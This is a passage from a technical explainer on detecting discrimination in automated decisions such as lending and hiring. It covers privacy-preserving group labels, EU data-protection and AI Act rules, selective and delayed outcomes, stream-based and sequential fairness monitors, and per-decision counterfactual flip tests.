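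Encrypted computation removes the need to trust a single holder. In secret sharing, a simple version, each applicant's device writes 1 for B or 0 for A and splits that number into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, in arithmetic that wraps round at some large value as a clock does at twelve. The bank gets one part and the charity the other, and neither part alone reveals anything. The bank announces which case numbers it approved. Each side adds up its parts for those cases, and the two totals add up to 450, the number of approved applicants from B. Doing the same for all cases gives 1,000 applicants from B, so B's selection rate is 45%. In 2022 Meta announced a survey of US Instagram users that would split their answers about race among several institutions in a similar way.

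The published totals can still reveal an individual's ethnicity. If B's total goes from 450 to 451 after one more approval, anyone who knows whose application it was also learns that person's ethnicity. This is a particular problem for an alert function that displays a new estimate after every decision. It can report in batches, or add random noise to each total, an approach known as differential privacy. Noise that typically shifts a count by about 3 people makes no practical difference to a rate of 450 out of 1,000, but it would shift a rate of 9 out of 20 by about 15 percentage points. A monitor that reports often also has to add more noise, because each new report reveals a little more about the people in the data.

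None of this corrects wrong labels. If the charity inferred them with BISG, encryption protects the guesses and leaves their errors in place.

### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists them: ethnicity and race, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data used to identify people, trade-union membership, political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups or to compare disabled applicants with others. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice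 ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can also fall under Article 9.

Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act was meant to be such a law, but only for providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them. Such systems include those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

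Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but never did, because the EU deleted it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* confirms. The Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced it with Article 4a, which is in force in December 2026.

Article 4a now extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to both providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys its loan model from a supplier can therefore run its own check for ethnic bias. The AI Act does not count rules written entirely by people as AI, so an operator using a hand-written points table would need another exception.

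The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. When the Commission proposed the change, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep that standard and to define the scope clearly, according to the National Law Review. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the member states then put strict necessity back into the text. The operator must also meet six conditions:

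- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, including by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the operator documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The operator deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
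- The operator's records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The deletion rule suits some alert functions better than others. A monitor of selection rates can add each decision to a running total and discard the applicant's group label immediately, but a monitor of equalized odds has to keep the label until the bank knows whether the applicant repaid, which could take years.

The ban on access by other parties creates a bigger problem for outside audits. Article 4a authorises providers and deployers, and an independent auditor is usually neither. The bank could calculate selection rates itself and share the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the bank's calculations. An auditor could instead collect labels from volunteers with their explicit consent. It is unclear whether secret sharing would comply, because the charity in the earlier example holds half of each label but can't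 read it. Lawmakers who want independent audits should clarify the rules on access, ideally by letting an accredited auditor see the data under the same safeguards.

The law also permits checks for bias well before it requires them. The Official Journal text postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine data for bias, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for deployers or for systems that are not high-risk.

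A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR itself, but it is still a proposal. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, explains that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was divided. The Commission's proposal includes an exception for sensitive data in AI, but a Council paper describes it as covering only developers and operators who end up with such data without aiming to process it. A bias check deliberately uses sensitive data, so this exception would not help.

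### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even if a bank knows every applicant's group, it cannot fill in the whole loan table, because it only learns whether approved applicants repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Out of 1,000 applicants from A, the bank sees 540 repay and 60 default, but it doesn't know whether the 400 it refused would have repaid. Out of 1,000 from B, it sees 360 repay and 90 default, and the other 550 outcomes are unknown.

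Calculating the true positive rate requires knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid. If none of A's would have, A's rate is 540/540, or 100%. If all of them would have, it is 540/940, or 57%. B's rate could be anywhere between 40% and 100%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 60 points in A's favour to 43 points in B's, so an alert based on these bounds alone would give the bank no useful information.

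Assumptions narrow the bounds. Suppose evidence from other lenders suggests that between 5% and 20% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid. The gap could then be anywhere from 20 points in A's favour to 6 points in B's. This range is more useful, but it still includes zero. It is also only as reliable as the evidence, since refused applicants who found a loan elsewhere may be better risks than those who didn't, or may have paid more interest.

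Some lenders instead predict the missing outcomes by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar files. If the model wrongly refuses good borrowers from B for reasons that don't show up in the files, the predictions will miss those borrowers too.

A more reliable remedy is for the bank to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, say a tenth of them (40 from A and 55 from B). On average, 6 of those from A and 4 of those from B would repay. Multiplying by ten gives 60 and 40 good borrowers among all those refused, and the correct true positive rate of 90% for both groups. But 85 of the 95 extra loans would go bad, which hurts the borrowers as well as the bank. And with only 40 test loans to A, its rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. The bank could reduce the losses by choosing more of its test loans from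 applicants just below the cut-off, as long as the calculation gives more weight to applicants who were less likely to be chosen.

Random decisions are easier to justify when mistakes do little harm. A benefits office that investigates only the claims its system flags won't find out about fraud in the others, but it can investigate a small random sample of them. Releasing or detaining people at random would be much harder to defend, so researchers sometimes use differences between human decision-makers instead. If a court assigns cases to judges by chance, the defendants whom lenient judges release offer some evidence about similar defendants whom strict judges would have detained.

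### Late and biased outcomes

Some outcomes are known only after a long delay. A bank that makes 200 loan decisions a week and waits a year to see who repays will have made more than 10,000 decisions before it can calculate its first true positive rate. With COMPAS records, the wait is two years. An alert based on missed payments in the first three months would be faster, but missing an early payment is slightly different from failing to repay, and members of one group may be more likely to miss an early payment and then catch up.

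Counting outcomes as they come in causes a further error. A borrower can default in the second month, but few borrowers finish repaying a five-year loan that soon, so the earliest outcomes are nearly all defaults. If the bank has recently begun to lend more to B, B's loans will be newer on average and its default rate will look worse. Comparing loans at the same age, for example one year after approval, avoids this.

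Recorded outcomes can also be wrong in ways that favour one group. Suppose 30% of defendants in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch two thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one third in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A tool that predicted these records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds exactly, while labelling twice the share of the more heavily policed group high-risk.

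In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in a US system that selected patients for extra care. The system used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could detect the bias because they had other health data to compare with the costs. An auditor with only the cost data would have concluded that the predictions were accurate for both groups.

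Demographic parity and paired tests avoid all these problems because they don't require outcome data. But selection rates don't account for real differences in repayment, so an operator can reasonably use both kinds of measure. An alert on selection rates can run from the first week, and a slower check on true positive rates can follow once outcomes are known.

### Small and intersecting groups

A system can treat women fairly on average, and members of B fairly on average, while discriminating against women from B. Suppose 500 people in each of these four groups apply for a loan:

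| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% approved | 60% approved | 55% |
| Group B | 60% approved | 50% approved | 55% |
| Both groups | 55% | 55% | 55% |

An alert on sex alone or ethnicity alone would not go off. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* includes an enforcement action over unequal treatment by age and sex together. The recruiting software of iTutor, a tutoring company, allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60, so it would have rejected a 57-year-old woman for her age but not a man of the same age. The law does not always recognise such combinations. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that treatment cannot be discriminatory on two characteristics combined if it is not discriminatory on either one separately.

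Checking every combination of characteristics leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and two categories of disability make 120 combinations. If 2,000 applicants were spread evenly across them, each would contain about 17 people, and a selection rate of 45% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Running 120 tests at the usual 5% level would also produce about six false alarms even if the system were perfectly fair. Stricter tests would prevent most of these, but they would miss more real discrimination.

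Statisticians often combine each small group's record with the rates for larger groups. If the bank approved 5 of 17 older women from B, the raw rate is 29%. If a statistical model predicts 45% from the rates for women, older people and B in general, and gives that prediction the weight of 50 applicants, the estimate becomes 41%. This makes false alarms less likely, but it also pulls the estimate towards the rate expected if nothing unusual happens to older women from B, which is the assumption the auditor wanted to test. An operator should therefore publish the raw count alongside the estimate, unless the group is so small that this would identify people.

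Collecting more records is better, either by pooling data from several years or from several operators that use the same model. However, pooling over time can hide a recent change, and competitors may be reluctant to share. An auditor can sometimes build a balanced test set instead. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built one from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament, whose sex was already known, so they could count errors. They found that commercial systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An auditor of the loan system can likewise invent as many applications from older women in B as the test requires. But invented applicants never repay or default, so this method can reveal unequal approvals but not unequal error rates.

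## Building an alert that watches a stream of decisions

Once the bank has chosen a measure and a tolerance and found a way to label applicants by group, it can attach an alert function to its loan system. The basic construction has five steps, which the software repeats for every decision:

1. Log the decision, with the date, a case number, the version of the model and any factor that the measure conditions on, such as an income band.
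2. Assign the applicant to a group. If the label is only a probability, split the applicant between the groups.
3. Update the estimate. Demographic parity needs only four running counts, which are the applicants and approvals in A and the applicants and approvals in B.
4. Compare the estimated gap with the tolerance.
5. Raise an alert if the gap is larger, and save the counts that produced it.

This alert would be easy to program, but it would work poorly. If the system approves the first applicant from A and refuses the first from B, the estimated gap is 100 percentage points. The check also runs thousands of times, and each time a chance gap could cause a false alarm. Most research on these monitors is about step 4, specifically how to separate real gaps from chance ones without waiting so long that the alert is useless.

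### Writing the requirement into the code

Programmers often write assertions, which are lines that stop a program if something impossible happens, such as a negative price. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, extended this idea to fairness. In their Python library, the programmer writes the requirement directly above the function that makes the decisions. For the loan system, a four-fifths requirement would look roughly like this:

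```
@spec(pr(approved | B) / pr(approved | A) > 0.8)
def decide(application): ...
```

Unlike an ordinary assertion, which can fail on a single run, a requirement on the ratio between two rates has to be checked over many decisions. The library therefore keeps a running total for each probability in the requirement and uses it to estimate that probability with a margin of error. If the requirement fails even at the most favourable values within those margins, the library reports a violation and halts the program.

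The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate is. For n applicants and a chance δ that the margin misses the true rate,

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 applicants per group and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 points. B's selection rate could be as high as 49.3% and A's as low as 55.7%, which gives a ratio of 0.89, so the library would not report a violation even though the observed ratio is 0.75. To report one, it would need about 6,600 applicants per group, and the result would still have only 90% confidence because each of the two margins has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking after every decision requires even wider margins, since the library has to divide the permitted chance of error among all its checks.

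The experiments also needed thousands of decisions. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky trained a classifier on census data to predict high incomes, ran it on simulated people, and required it to select qualified women at least 0.9 times as often as qualified men. The actual ratio was about 0.7, and the library needed about 8,000 decisions to report a violation with 85% confidence. When they altered the classifier to favour men more, the ratio fell to about 0.6 and the library needed about 3,800. They reply that a large company may receive thousands of applications a day, but that is little help to a small lender. More usefully, they suggest that a developer can watch the estimate and start investigating once it settles, before the margin of error is small enough to confirm or rule out a violation. *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) presents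 AVOIR, a system built to reduce the number of observations a runtime monitor needs.

The library can also check whether similar people receive the same decision. One test counted two people as similar if their education levels differed by at most two, and required that fewer than 5% of similar pairs receive different decisions. The actual figure was about 45%, and the library detected the violation after about 5,000 decisions. It must store every past decision so that it can compare each new one with all of them. With a million stored, this took about 0.6 seconds per decision, which is manageable. The definition of similarity is a bigger weakness, because two people with similar schooling can differ in many ways that matter for pay.

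### Monitors that read a stream of events

A check inside the decision code depends on the people who maintain that code. A stream monitor is a separate program that reads events as the decision system produces them, so someone else can run it. RTLola is a language for writing such monitors, and engineers have also used it to monitor drones and computer networks. An RTLola specification has input streams that carry the incoming data, output streams that hold values calculated from that data, and triggers that define the conditions for an alert.

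A stream monitor is particularly useful when the facts about one person arrive at different times. The COMPAS monitor in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* works like this:

1. A screening event arrives with a defendant's number, group and risk score. The monitor opens a record for that defendant and counts any score above 6 as high-risk.
2. If the defendant reoffends, another event arrives with the same number, and the monitor adds it to the open record.
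3. After 730 days, the monitor adds the result to the group's totals and deletes the record.
4. Once a day, it compares the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates, and raises an alert if the largest difference between any two groups exceeds the tolerance.

Matching events by number also matters because the statistics treat each case as independent. If a bank issues a new case number every time someone reapplies, an applicant whom the model refuses ten times can count as ten people.

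The RTLola specification for true positive rates alone took 30 lines. Baumeister and colleagues shortened it to 13 in FairMon by adding operators for conditional probabilities. A check for demographic parity in the loan system needs only one line:

```
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: groupB) - approved.prob(given: ¬groupB)) > 0.1
```

Here "abs" gives the size of the gap, whichever group it favours, and "¬" means "not". The user can limit each probability to a recent period or stabilise it while there is little data.

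An operator still needs to check that a short specification tests the intended measure. The FairMon paper's one-line example of equalized odds compares only false positive rates. An operator who copied it would get no alert if the loan system approved 90% of good borrowers from group A and 60% of those from group B, as long as it approved bad borrowers from both groups at the same rate. The operator would need to add a similar line comparing true positive rates.

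### Damping early false alarms

A prior is an assumption about the selection rate that the monitor starts with and gradually replaces with data. The prior has a weight, which works like a number of imaginary past applicants added to each group:

estimate = (approvals + prior × weight) / (applicants + weight)

With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 24, each group starts with 24 imaginary applicants, 12 of them approved. The table shows the effect for a hiring system with a tolerance of 0.1.

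| Accepted so far | Raw gap | Estimate for women | Estimate for men | Estimated gap | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 women, 5 of 10 men | 0.30 | 14/34 = 0.41 | 17/34 = 0.50 | 0.09 | No |
| 8 of 40 women, 20 of 40 men | 0.30 | 20/64 = 0.31 | 32/64 = 0.50 | 0.19 | Yes |

The raw gap is the same in both rows, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for it in the second. If a fair system accepts half of each group, the raw gap after 10 applicants from each will exceed 0.1 about half the time. With the prior, the gap will exceed 0.1 about 12% of the time.

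*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* tested these settings on simulated hiring. A fair system accepted both men and women with probability 0.5, while an unfair one accepted men with probability 0.5 and women with probability 0.2. The monitor raised no alerts about the fair system, even though its early estimates were erratic. It raised alerts about the unfair system constantly from about time point 85. These results are encouraging, but a gap of 30 percentage points is large, and the prior happened to match the fair system's true acceptance rate exactly.

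A badly chosen prior can cause false alarms when the groups differ in size. Suppose a scholarship fund has accepted 5% of applicants from each group, 50 of 1,000 from A and 1 of 20 from B, and the monitor's estimates, using the same prior and weight for both, are 6% for A and 30% for B. The monitor would report a 24-point gap even though the acceptance rates are equal. The prior should therefore be close to the expected selection rate. A university that knows its number of places and applicants can use their ratio as the prior and update it as more people apply.

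The same researchers suggest choosing the weight and tolerance by first running the monitor on simulated decisions. They generated 2,000 rounds of university seminar applications, with 100 applicants each, and allocated places in four ways: by order of application, at random, by qualifications, and by a rule that tried to equalise acceptance rates for men and women. With a weight of 80 and a tolerance of 0.1, random allocation produced 187 times as many alerts as the equalising rule, but with a weight of 30 it produced only about six times as many. Low settings generally caused many alerts. At a weight of 54 and a tolerance of 0.085, even the equalising rule produced 1,031 alerts over 200,000 events.

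An operator should be careful about using the 187-fold contrast as a target, because random allocation does not discriminate. When one sex got more places in a round, the gap was real but arose by chance. To choose settings for detecting discrimination, the bank should simulate a fair loan system and one with the smallest gap it would want to catch, then count false alarms in the first and measure how long the alert takes to detect the gap in the second.

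### Reporting an interval after every event

A prior makes early estimates less erratic, but it does not show how uncertain they are. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues have developed monitors that output a range of plausible values for the gap after each event. A bank can then tell whether an estimated gap of 15 points might really be 5 or is almost certainly between 14 and 16. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, each update took less than a millisecond.

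A monitor that reports a 95% interval can be *pointwise sound*, meaning it has at least a 95% chance of being right at any one moment chosen in advance, or *uniformly sound*, meaning it has at least a 95% chance of never being wrong. The pointwise guarantee is enough for a report the bank publishes once, on a fixed date, but it is too weak for an alert that could go off at any time. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) points out that a pointwise sound monitor that runs forever will almost surely be wrong at least once.

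The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. To compare two groups, the monitor matches each applicant from A with one from B and averages the differences between their decisions. After t pairs, the pointwise margin is

margin = √( (σ² / 2t) × ln(2/δ) )

where σ is the width of the range the difference can take, here 2 because it runs from −1 to 1. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%, the margin is 8.6 points, so the interval for the loan system's 15-point gap runs from about 6 to 24. The published formula for the uniform version gives a margin of about 19 points, so that interval still includes zero. The bank would need about 1,600 pairs to rule out a gap of zero at every moment.

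Both calculations assume that the chances of each outcome stay the same over time. A monitor that can see only part of what the decision system uses needs more assumptions, because one observation may then depend on another in hidden ways. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* requires a system that is *stationary*, meaning it has settled into a steady pattern, and that does not repeat in a fixed cycle. Someone must also supply an upper limit on the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long the effect of past events takes to fade.

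An outside watchdog may find this limit hard to supply. A limit that is too low invalidates the guarantee, while one four times too high doubles the width of the interval. Operators should give the monitor the full data if they can, because the version with full data needs fewer assumptions and is considerably more accurate.

The quantity that the interval estimates also matters. Suppose the bank picks at random between two suppliers' models, one favouring A and the other B. The bank is fair when averaged over both possible choices, but its real applicants face whichever biased model it picked. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* uses a similar example with two biased coins to explain why it measures fairness over the actual run of events.

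### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The bank could also use an ordinary significance test to decide whether a gap is real, but repeating the test as data accumulate makes a false alarm more likely. At the 5% level, a fair system has a 5% chance of failing a single test. The chance of failing at least once rises to about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests and about 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the bank keeps testing indefinitely.

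This happens because the test compares the gap with its margin of error. In a fair system, both shrink as data accumulate, so their ratio keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. A monitor that compares the gap itself with a 10-point tolerance avoids this problem because the gap in a fair system settles near zero. Most of its false alarms come early, which is why a prior helps.

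Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the repeated test with a betting game. An imaginary sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. For each pair, the sceptic stakes a fraction λ of the money on A doing better:

new money = old money × [1 + λ × (D_A − D_B)]

D is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the system approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, the sceptic's money grows by the fraction λ. It shrinks by that fraction in the opposite case and doesn't change if both applicants get the same decision. A negative λ is a bet that the system favours B.

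If the loan system selects both groups at the same rate, wins and losses balance on average, whatever stakes are chosen in advance. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1 in 20 chance that the money ever reaches 20 units. The bank can therefore check the total after every pair and raise an alert at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the monitor runs.

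In the loan example, A's applicant is approved and B's refused in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. The stake that makes the money grow fastest is (0.33 − 0.18) / (0.33 + 0.18) = 0.29. The average growth per pair, on a logarithmic scale, is then

0.33 × ln(1.29) + 0.18 × ln(0.71) = 0.0224

Since ln(20) is about 3.0, the money should reach the alarm level after about 3.0 / 0.0224 = 134 pairs. If the bank makes 200 decisions a week, split evenly between the groups, that takes less than two weeks.

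A real monitor would take longer, because nobody knows the best stake beforehand. The algorithm starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, up to half the money in either direction. Smaller gaps also take much longer to detect. If the gap were 7.5 points instead of 15, detection would take about 525 pairs even with the best stake.

These figures are for detecting *any* gap, whereas an operator usually wants to know whether the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. To test this, the sceptic plays two games at once, one for each direction, and subtracts ε from every result:

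new money = old money × [1 + λ × (D_A − D_B − ε)]

Each game now has an alarm level of 40, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. The table gives approximate numbers of pairs for the loan system's 15-point gap, with the best fixed stake in each case.

| What the monitor has to establish | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| There is some gap | 134 |
| The gap is larger than 5 points | 370 |
| The gap is larger than 10 points | 1,450 |

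A tolerance close to the true gap therefore delays the alert. At 100 pairs a week and a 10-point tolerance, the bank would wait more than three months for an alert. If one group is much smaller, the wait depends mainly on how quickly its members apply.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit-default, census and health-insurance data, using models that did not give both groups equal true positive rates. They compared it with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how often chance produces an equally large gap. Without a correction for repetition, these tests raised far too many false alarms. They sometimes detected unfairness sooner than betting, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. Halving the permitted error with each new test kept false alarms down but slowed detection. At a given false alarm rate, betting was almost always the fastest.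 The comparison did not include other sequential tests, so it shows that betting is better than misusing ordinary tests but not whether it is the best sequential method.

### Systems that change while the monitor runs

Suppose the loan system treats A and B alike for 10,000 applicants from each group, and then the bank retrains it and a 15-point gap opens. A monitor that averages over the whole history will not show a 10-point gap until the system has processed another 20,000 applicants from each group, because the earlier decisions lower the average. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest a sliding window, which discards older decisions, and FairMon includes one as an option.

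An alert with a shorter window reacts faster but is less reliable. The table uses a tolerance of 10 points, and its false-alarm figures are for a fair system that approves half of each group.

| Applicants per group in the window | New applicants per group before a 15-point gap shows as 10 | Chance of a false alarm at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 14% |
| 250 | 167 | 2% |
| 500 | 333 | 0.1% |
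| Whole history | 20,000 | Practically zero |

The last column applies to a single moment. The moving window keeps producing new samples, so even a window of 500 will eventually raise a false alarm. FairMon's windows also cover a fixed length of time rather than a fixed number of people, so a 30-day window could contain 400 applicants from B in spring and 60 in August. A bank could reasonably run a short window with a loose tolerance to catch sudden failures, and a long one with a tight tolerance to catch small, lasting gaps.

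The betting test can also detect a change without a window. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues ran a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. Detection took longer, but the betting test stayed within its permitted false alarm rate, while the corrected permutation tests often exceeded theirs. The betting test will usually detect a gap that opens and then closes if the gap lasts long enough, but this is not guaranteed.

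A bank that retrains its model every month might restart the betting test each time, so that any alert concerns the current version. Each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over twelve months could reach 46%. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 240 would keep the yearly chance below 5%, but detecting the loan system's gap would then take about 245 pairs instead of 134.

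Sometimes the decisions themselves cause the change. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* gives the example of a bank that tries to approve eligible applicants from two groups equally often, and so lends to people in the poorer group who are less able to repay. Many default, their credit scores fall, and the gap between the groups' average scores widens. An alert on approval rates would not go off, so the paper proposes a monitor that tracks the score gap instead.

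That monitor needs a *change function*, a rule that gives the effect of each event on the group's average. For example, a repayment might raise the borrower's score by one point, which would raise the average of a group of N people by 1/N. The researchers tested the monitor in a lending simulator, where such a rule can be exact. A real bank would find it harder to write an exact rule, because people's credit scores also change with their other debts, job losses and dealings with other lenders.

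No statistical method can handle every possible change. Cano and colleagues prove this with a coin that lands tails until some unknown step and heads after that. Before the switch, nobody can distinguish it from a coin that always lands tails. An alert function can therefore measure exactly how the bank has treated past applicants, but estimating how the bank will treat future ones requires an assumption about how the system changes.

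### Tests on real records

In the best-known test on real decisions, *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* replays the COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. The researchers sorted ProPublica's data on screenings from 2013 and 2014 by date and fed it to the monitor as if it were arriving live. They used a tolerance of 0.1 and a prior of 0.5 with a weight of 100. Once the two-year wait for outcomes was over, the false positive rates for Black and white defendants diverged so quickly that the monitor raised an alert in less than a month, and the gap then stayed well above the tolerance.

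ProPublica published its investigation in 2016, so a live monitor would have found the disparity about a year earlier. The researchers argue that two years matter comparatively little for a tool that courts use for a long time. This is a fair point about later defendants, but the alert would have come after COMPAS had scored every defendant in the file. A court that wanted an earlier warning would have to monitor the share of each group that COMPAS rates high-risk.

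Baumeister and colleagues tested FairMon on live public data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report the reasons for their content-moderation decisions, and the EU publishes these reports in a database. The researchers examined how often the Google Play store moderated content automatically in December 2025. Throughout the month, more than 90% of decisions on Italian and English content were automated. The share for German content varied widely and often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends.

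They suggest that a shortage of moderators who speak certain languages may explain the differences. The weekend pattern seems to fit a simpler explanation, that Google's German-speaking moderators mostly work on weekdays. The data are not enough to show which explanation is right. The test showed that outsiders can monitor a platform using records it must publish by law, but it did not measure discrimination against a protected group. Language is at most a proxy for ethnicity or national origin, and automatic moderation is not necessarily worse for the person affected. The volume of data is also a practical obstacle. Instagram alone adds about 5.5 million records a day, though selecting only the relevant ones before downloading cut the loading time by 93%.

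Commercial monitoring products use many of the same components. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, lets an operator choose a bias measure and an allowed range, then recalculates the measure on a schedule. It estimates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the recorded decisions, and raises an alert if the whole interval lies outside the range. Because this rule is cautious, a system well inside the range will rarely cause a false alarm. For a system close to the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each scheduled check, as with any repeated test. A buyer should ask the vendor whether the stated confidence level applies to each check or to the whole period of use.

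### What an alert leaves open

A system may be unfair even if no alert goes off, especially if few people have applied. Ferrara's advice to report the smallest detectable disparity therefore applies to alert functions too, so that no one mistakes a month without alerts for evidence that the system is fair.

An alert also does not reveal the cause. The same 15-point gap can appear because the model is using postcode as a proxy, because a supplier has started sending incomplete files for one district, or because a new advertising campaign has attracted applicants from B with lower incomes. In the last case, the model may not have changed at all. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky deliberately limited their library to observing real decisions, so it cannot test hypothetical applications to see what would have changed the result. Logging the model version and the main inputs helps investigators narrow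 down the possibilities, but they usually need further tests to confirm a cause.

Above all, an alert about a group does not identify which people the system wronged. The bank refused 550 applicants from B. If it had approved B at the same rate as A, it would have refused 400, so 150 more people would have received loans. The four running counts don't show which 150, and the bank would have refused some of the 550 under any reasonable policy. Even in the simulated hiring test, where the researchers had built in the discrimination themselves, they could not have identified the particular women who lost a job because of it.

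## Flagging single decisions as they are made

To identify the people affected, some alert functions check each decision and flag possible discrimination before the decision takes effect. They can rerun the case with the protected characteristic changed, search for similar past cases with different outcomes, or refer doubtful decisions to a person.

### Rerunning one application

The flip test is a paired test on a live case. It has four steps:

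1. Score the application as submitted and record the decision.
2. Copy the application and change the protected characteristic, or a signal of it such as a first name.
3. Score the copy with the same version of the system.
4. If the two decisions differ, hold the original and flag it.

Suppose a bank's model gives loan applicants one point for each 1,000 of yearly income and two points for each year in their current job, deducts five points from women, and approves anyone with at least 50. A woman who earns 34,000 and has spent nine years in her job gets 34 + 18 − 5 = 47 points, so the model refuses her. Running the model once more with her sex changed to male gives 52 points and an approval, which shows that she was refused because of her sex. The test needs no data on other applicants, so it works from the first decision.

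*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool of this kind for hiring software. The tool sets every candidate's protected characteristics to those of the advantaged group and scores the candidate again. Barach tested it on two simple models trained for the purpose, one on US census records and one on the COMPAS records. In the census test, where a high income stood in for being selected, 8.0% of decisions changed. Only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. The rest were acceptances that became rejections, so most flags concerned people whose characteristics had helped them. In the COMPAS test, 2.7% of decisions changed, nearly all of them unfavourable ones.

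One rejected candidate in the census test scored 28.1 before the change and 66.3 after it. The tool's explanation listed deductions of 9.8 points for sex, 7.2 for age and 4.5 for race. These add up to 21.5 points, but the score rose by about 38. The deductions come from a simplified copy of the model, so a reviewer should trust them less than the two scores.

Barach also ranks decisions by how far the score moved, so that staff can review the largest shifts first. Reviewing the top 5% finds 55% of the candidates whose rejection would have changed, compared with 6% if staff pick cases by group membership. But finding 80% of them requires reviewing 34% of all decisions. The ranking seems unnecessary, because the same two scores already show which rejections would have changed. A list of those rejections would include every such candidate and make up less than 1% of all decisions.

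These models always give the same application the same score, but a language model may not. If it approves a borderline application half the time, two runs on identical text will give different decisions half the time. A flip test that ran each version once would raise many false alarms. The operator needs to run each version repeatedly or, where the supplier allows it, read the model's probability of answering "yes".

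### Changing the proxies too

Suppose the bank deletes the sex field and retrains its model. The new model deducts two points for each year of part-time work in the past ten years, and far more women than men have worked part-time. The same applicant worked part-time for four years, two while studying and two while caring for her children. The table shows her score when the test changes different parts of her application.

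| What the test changes | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 + 18 − 8 = 44 | Refused |
| Recorded sex | 34 + 18 − 8 = 44 | Refused |
| Sex and the two childcare years | 34 + 18 − 4 = 48 | Refused |
| Sex, the childcare years and 3,000 of pay lost through them | 37 + 18 − 4 = 51 | Approved |

Changing only the recorded sex has no effect, although the deduction for part-time work still falls mostly on women.

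Changing the proxies requires a causal model, as counterfactual fairness does. Here the flag depends on whether this applicant would have earned more as a man. Someone might argue that she would have taken the same years off as a man, or that part-time work is a fair sign of repayment risk whoever does it. The bank cannot settle this from its records, because nobody can observe her career as a man.

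*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) notes that competing causal models can rest on untestable assumptions, and points to ways of approximately satisfying several models at once. A bank could do something similar by running every row of the table and showing a reviewer all the results, so the reviewer could at least see which assumption the flag depends on.

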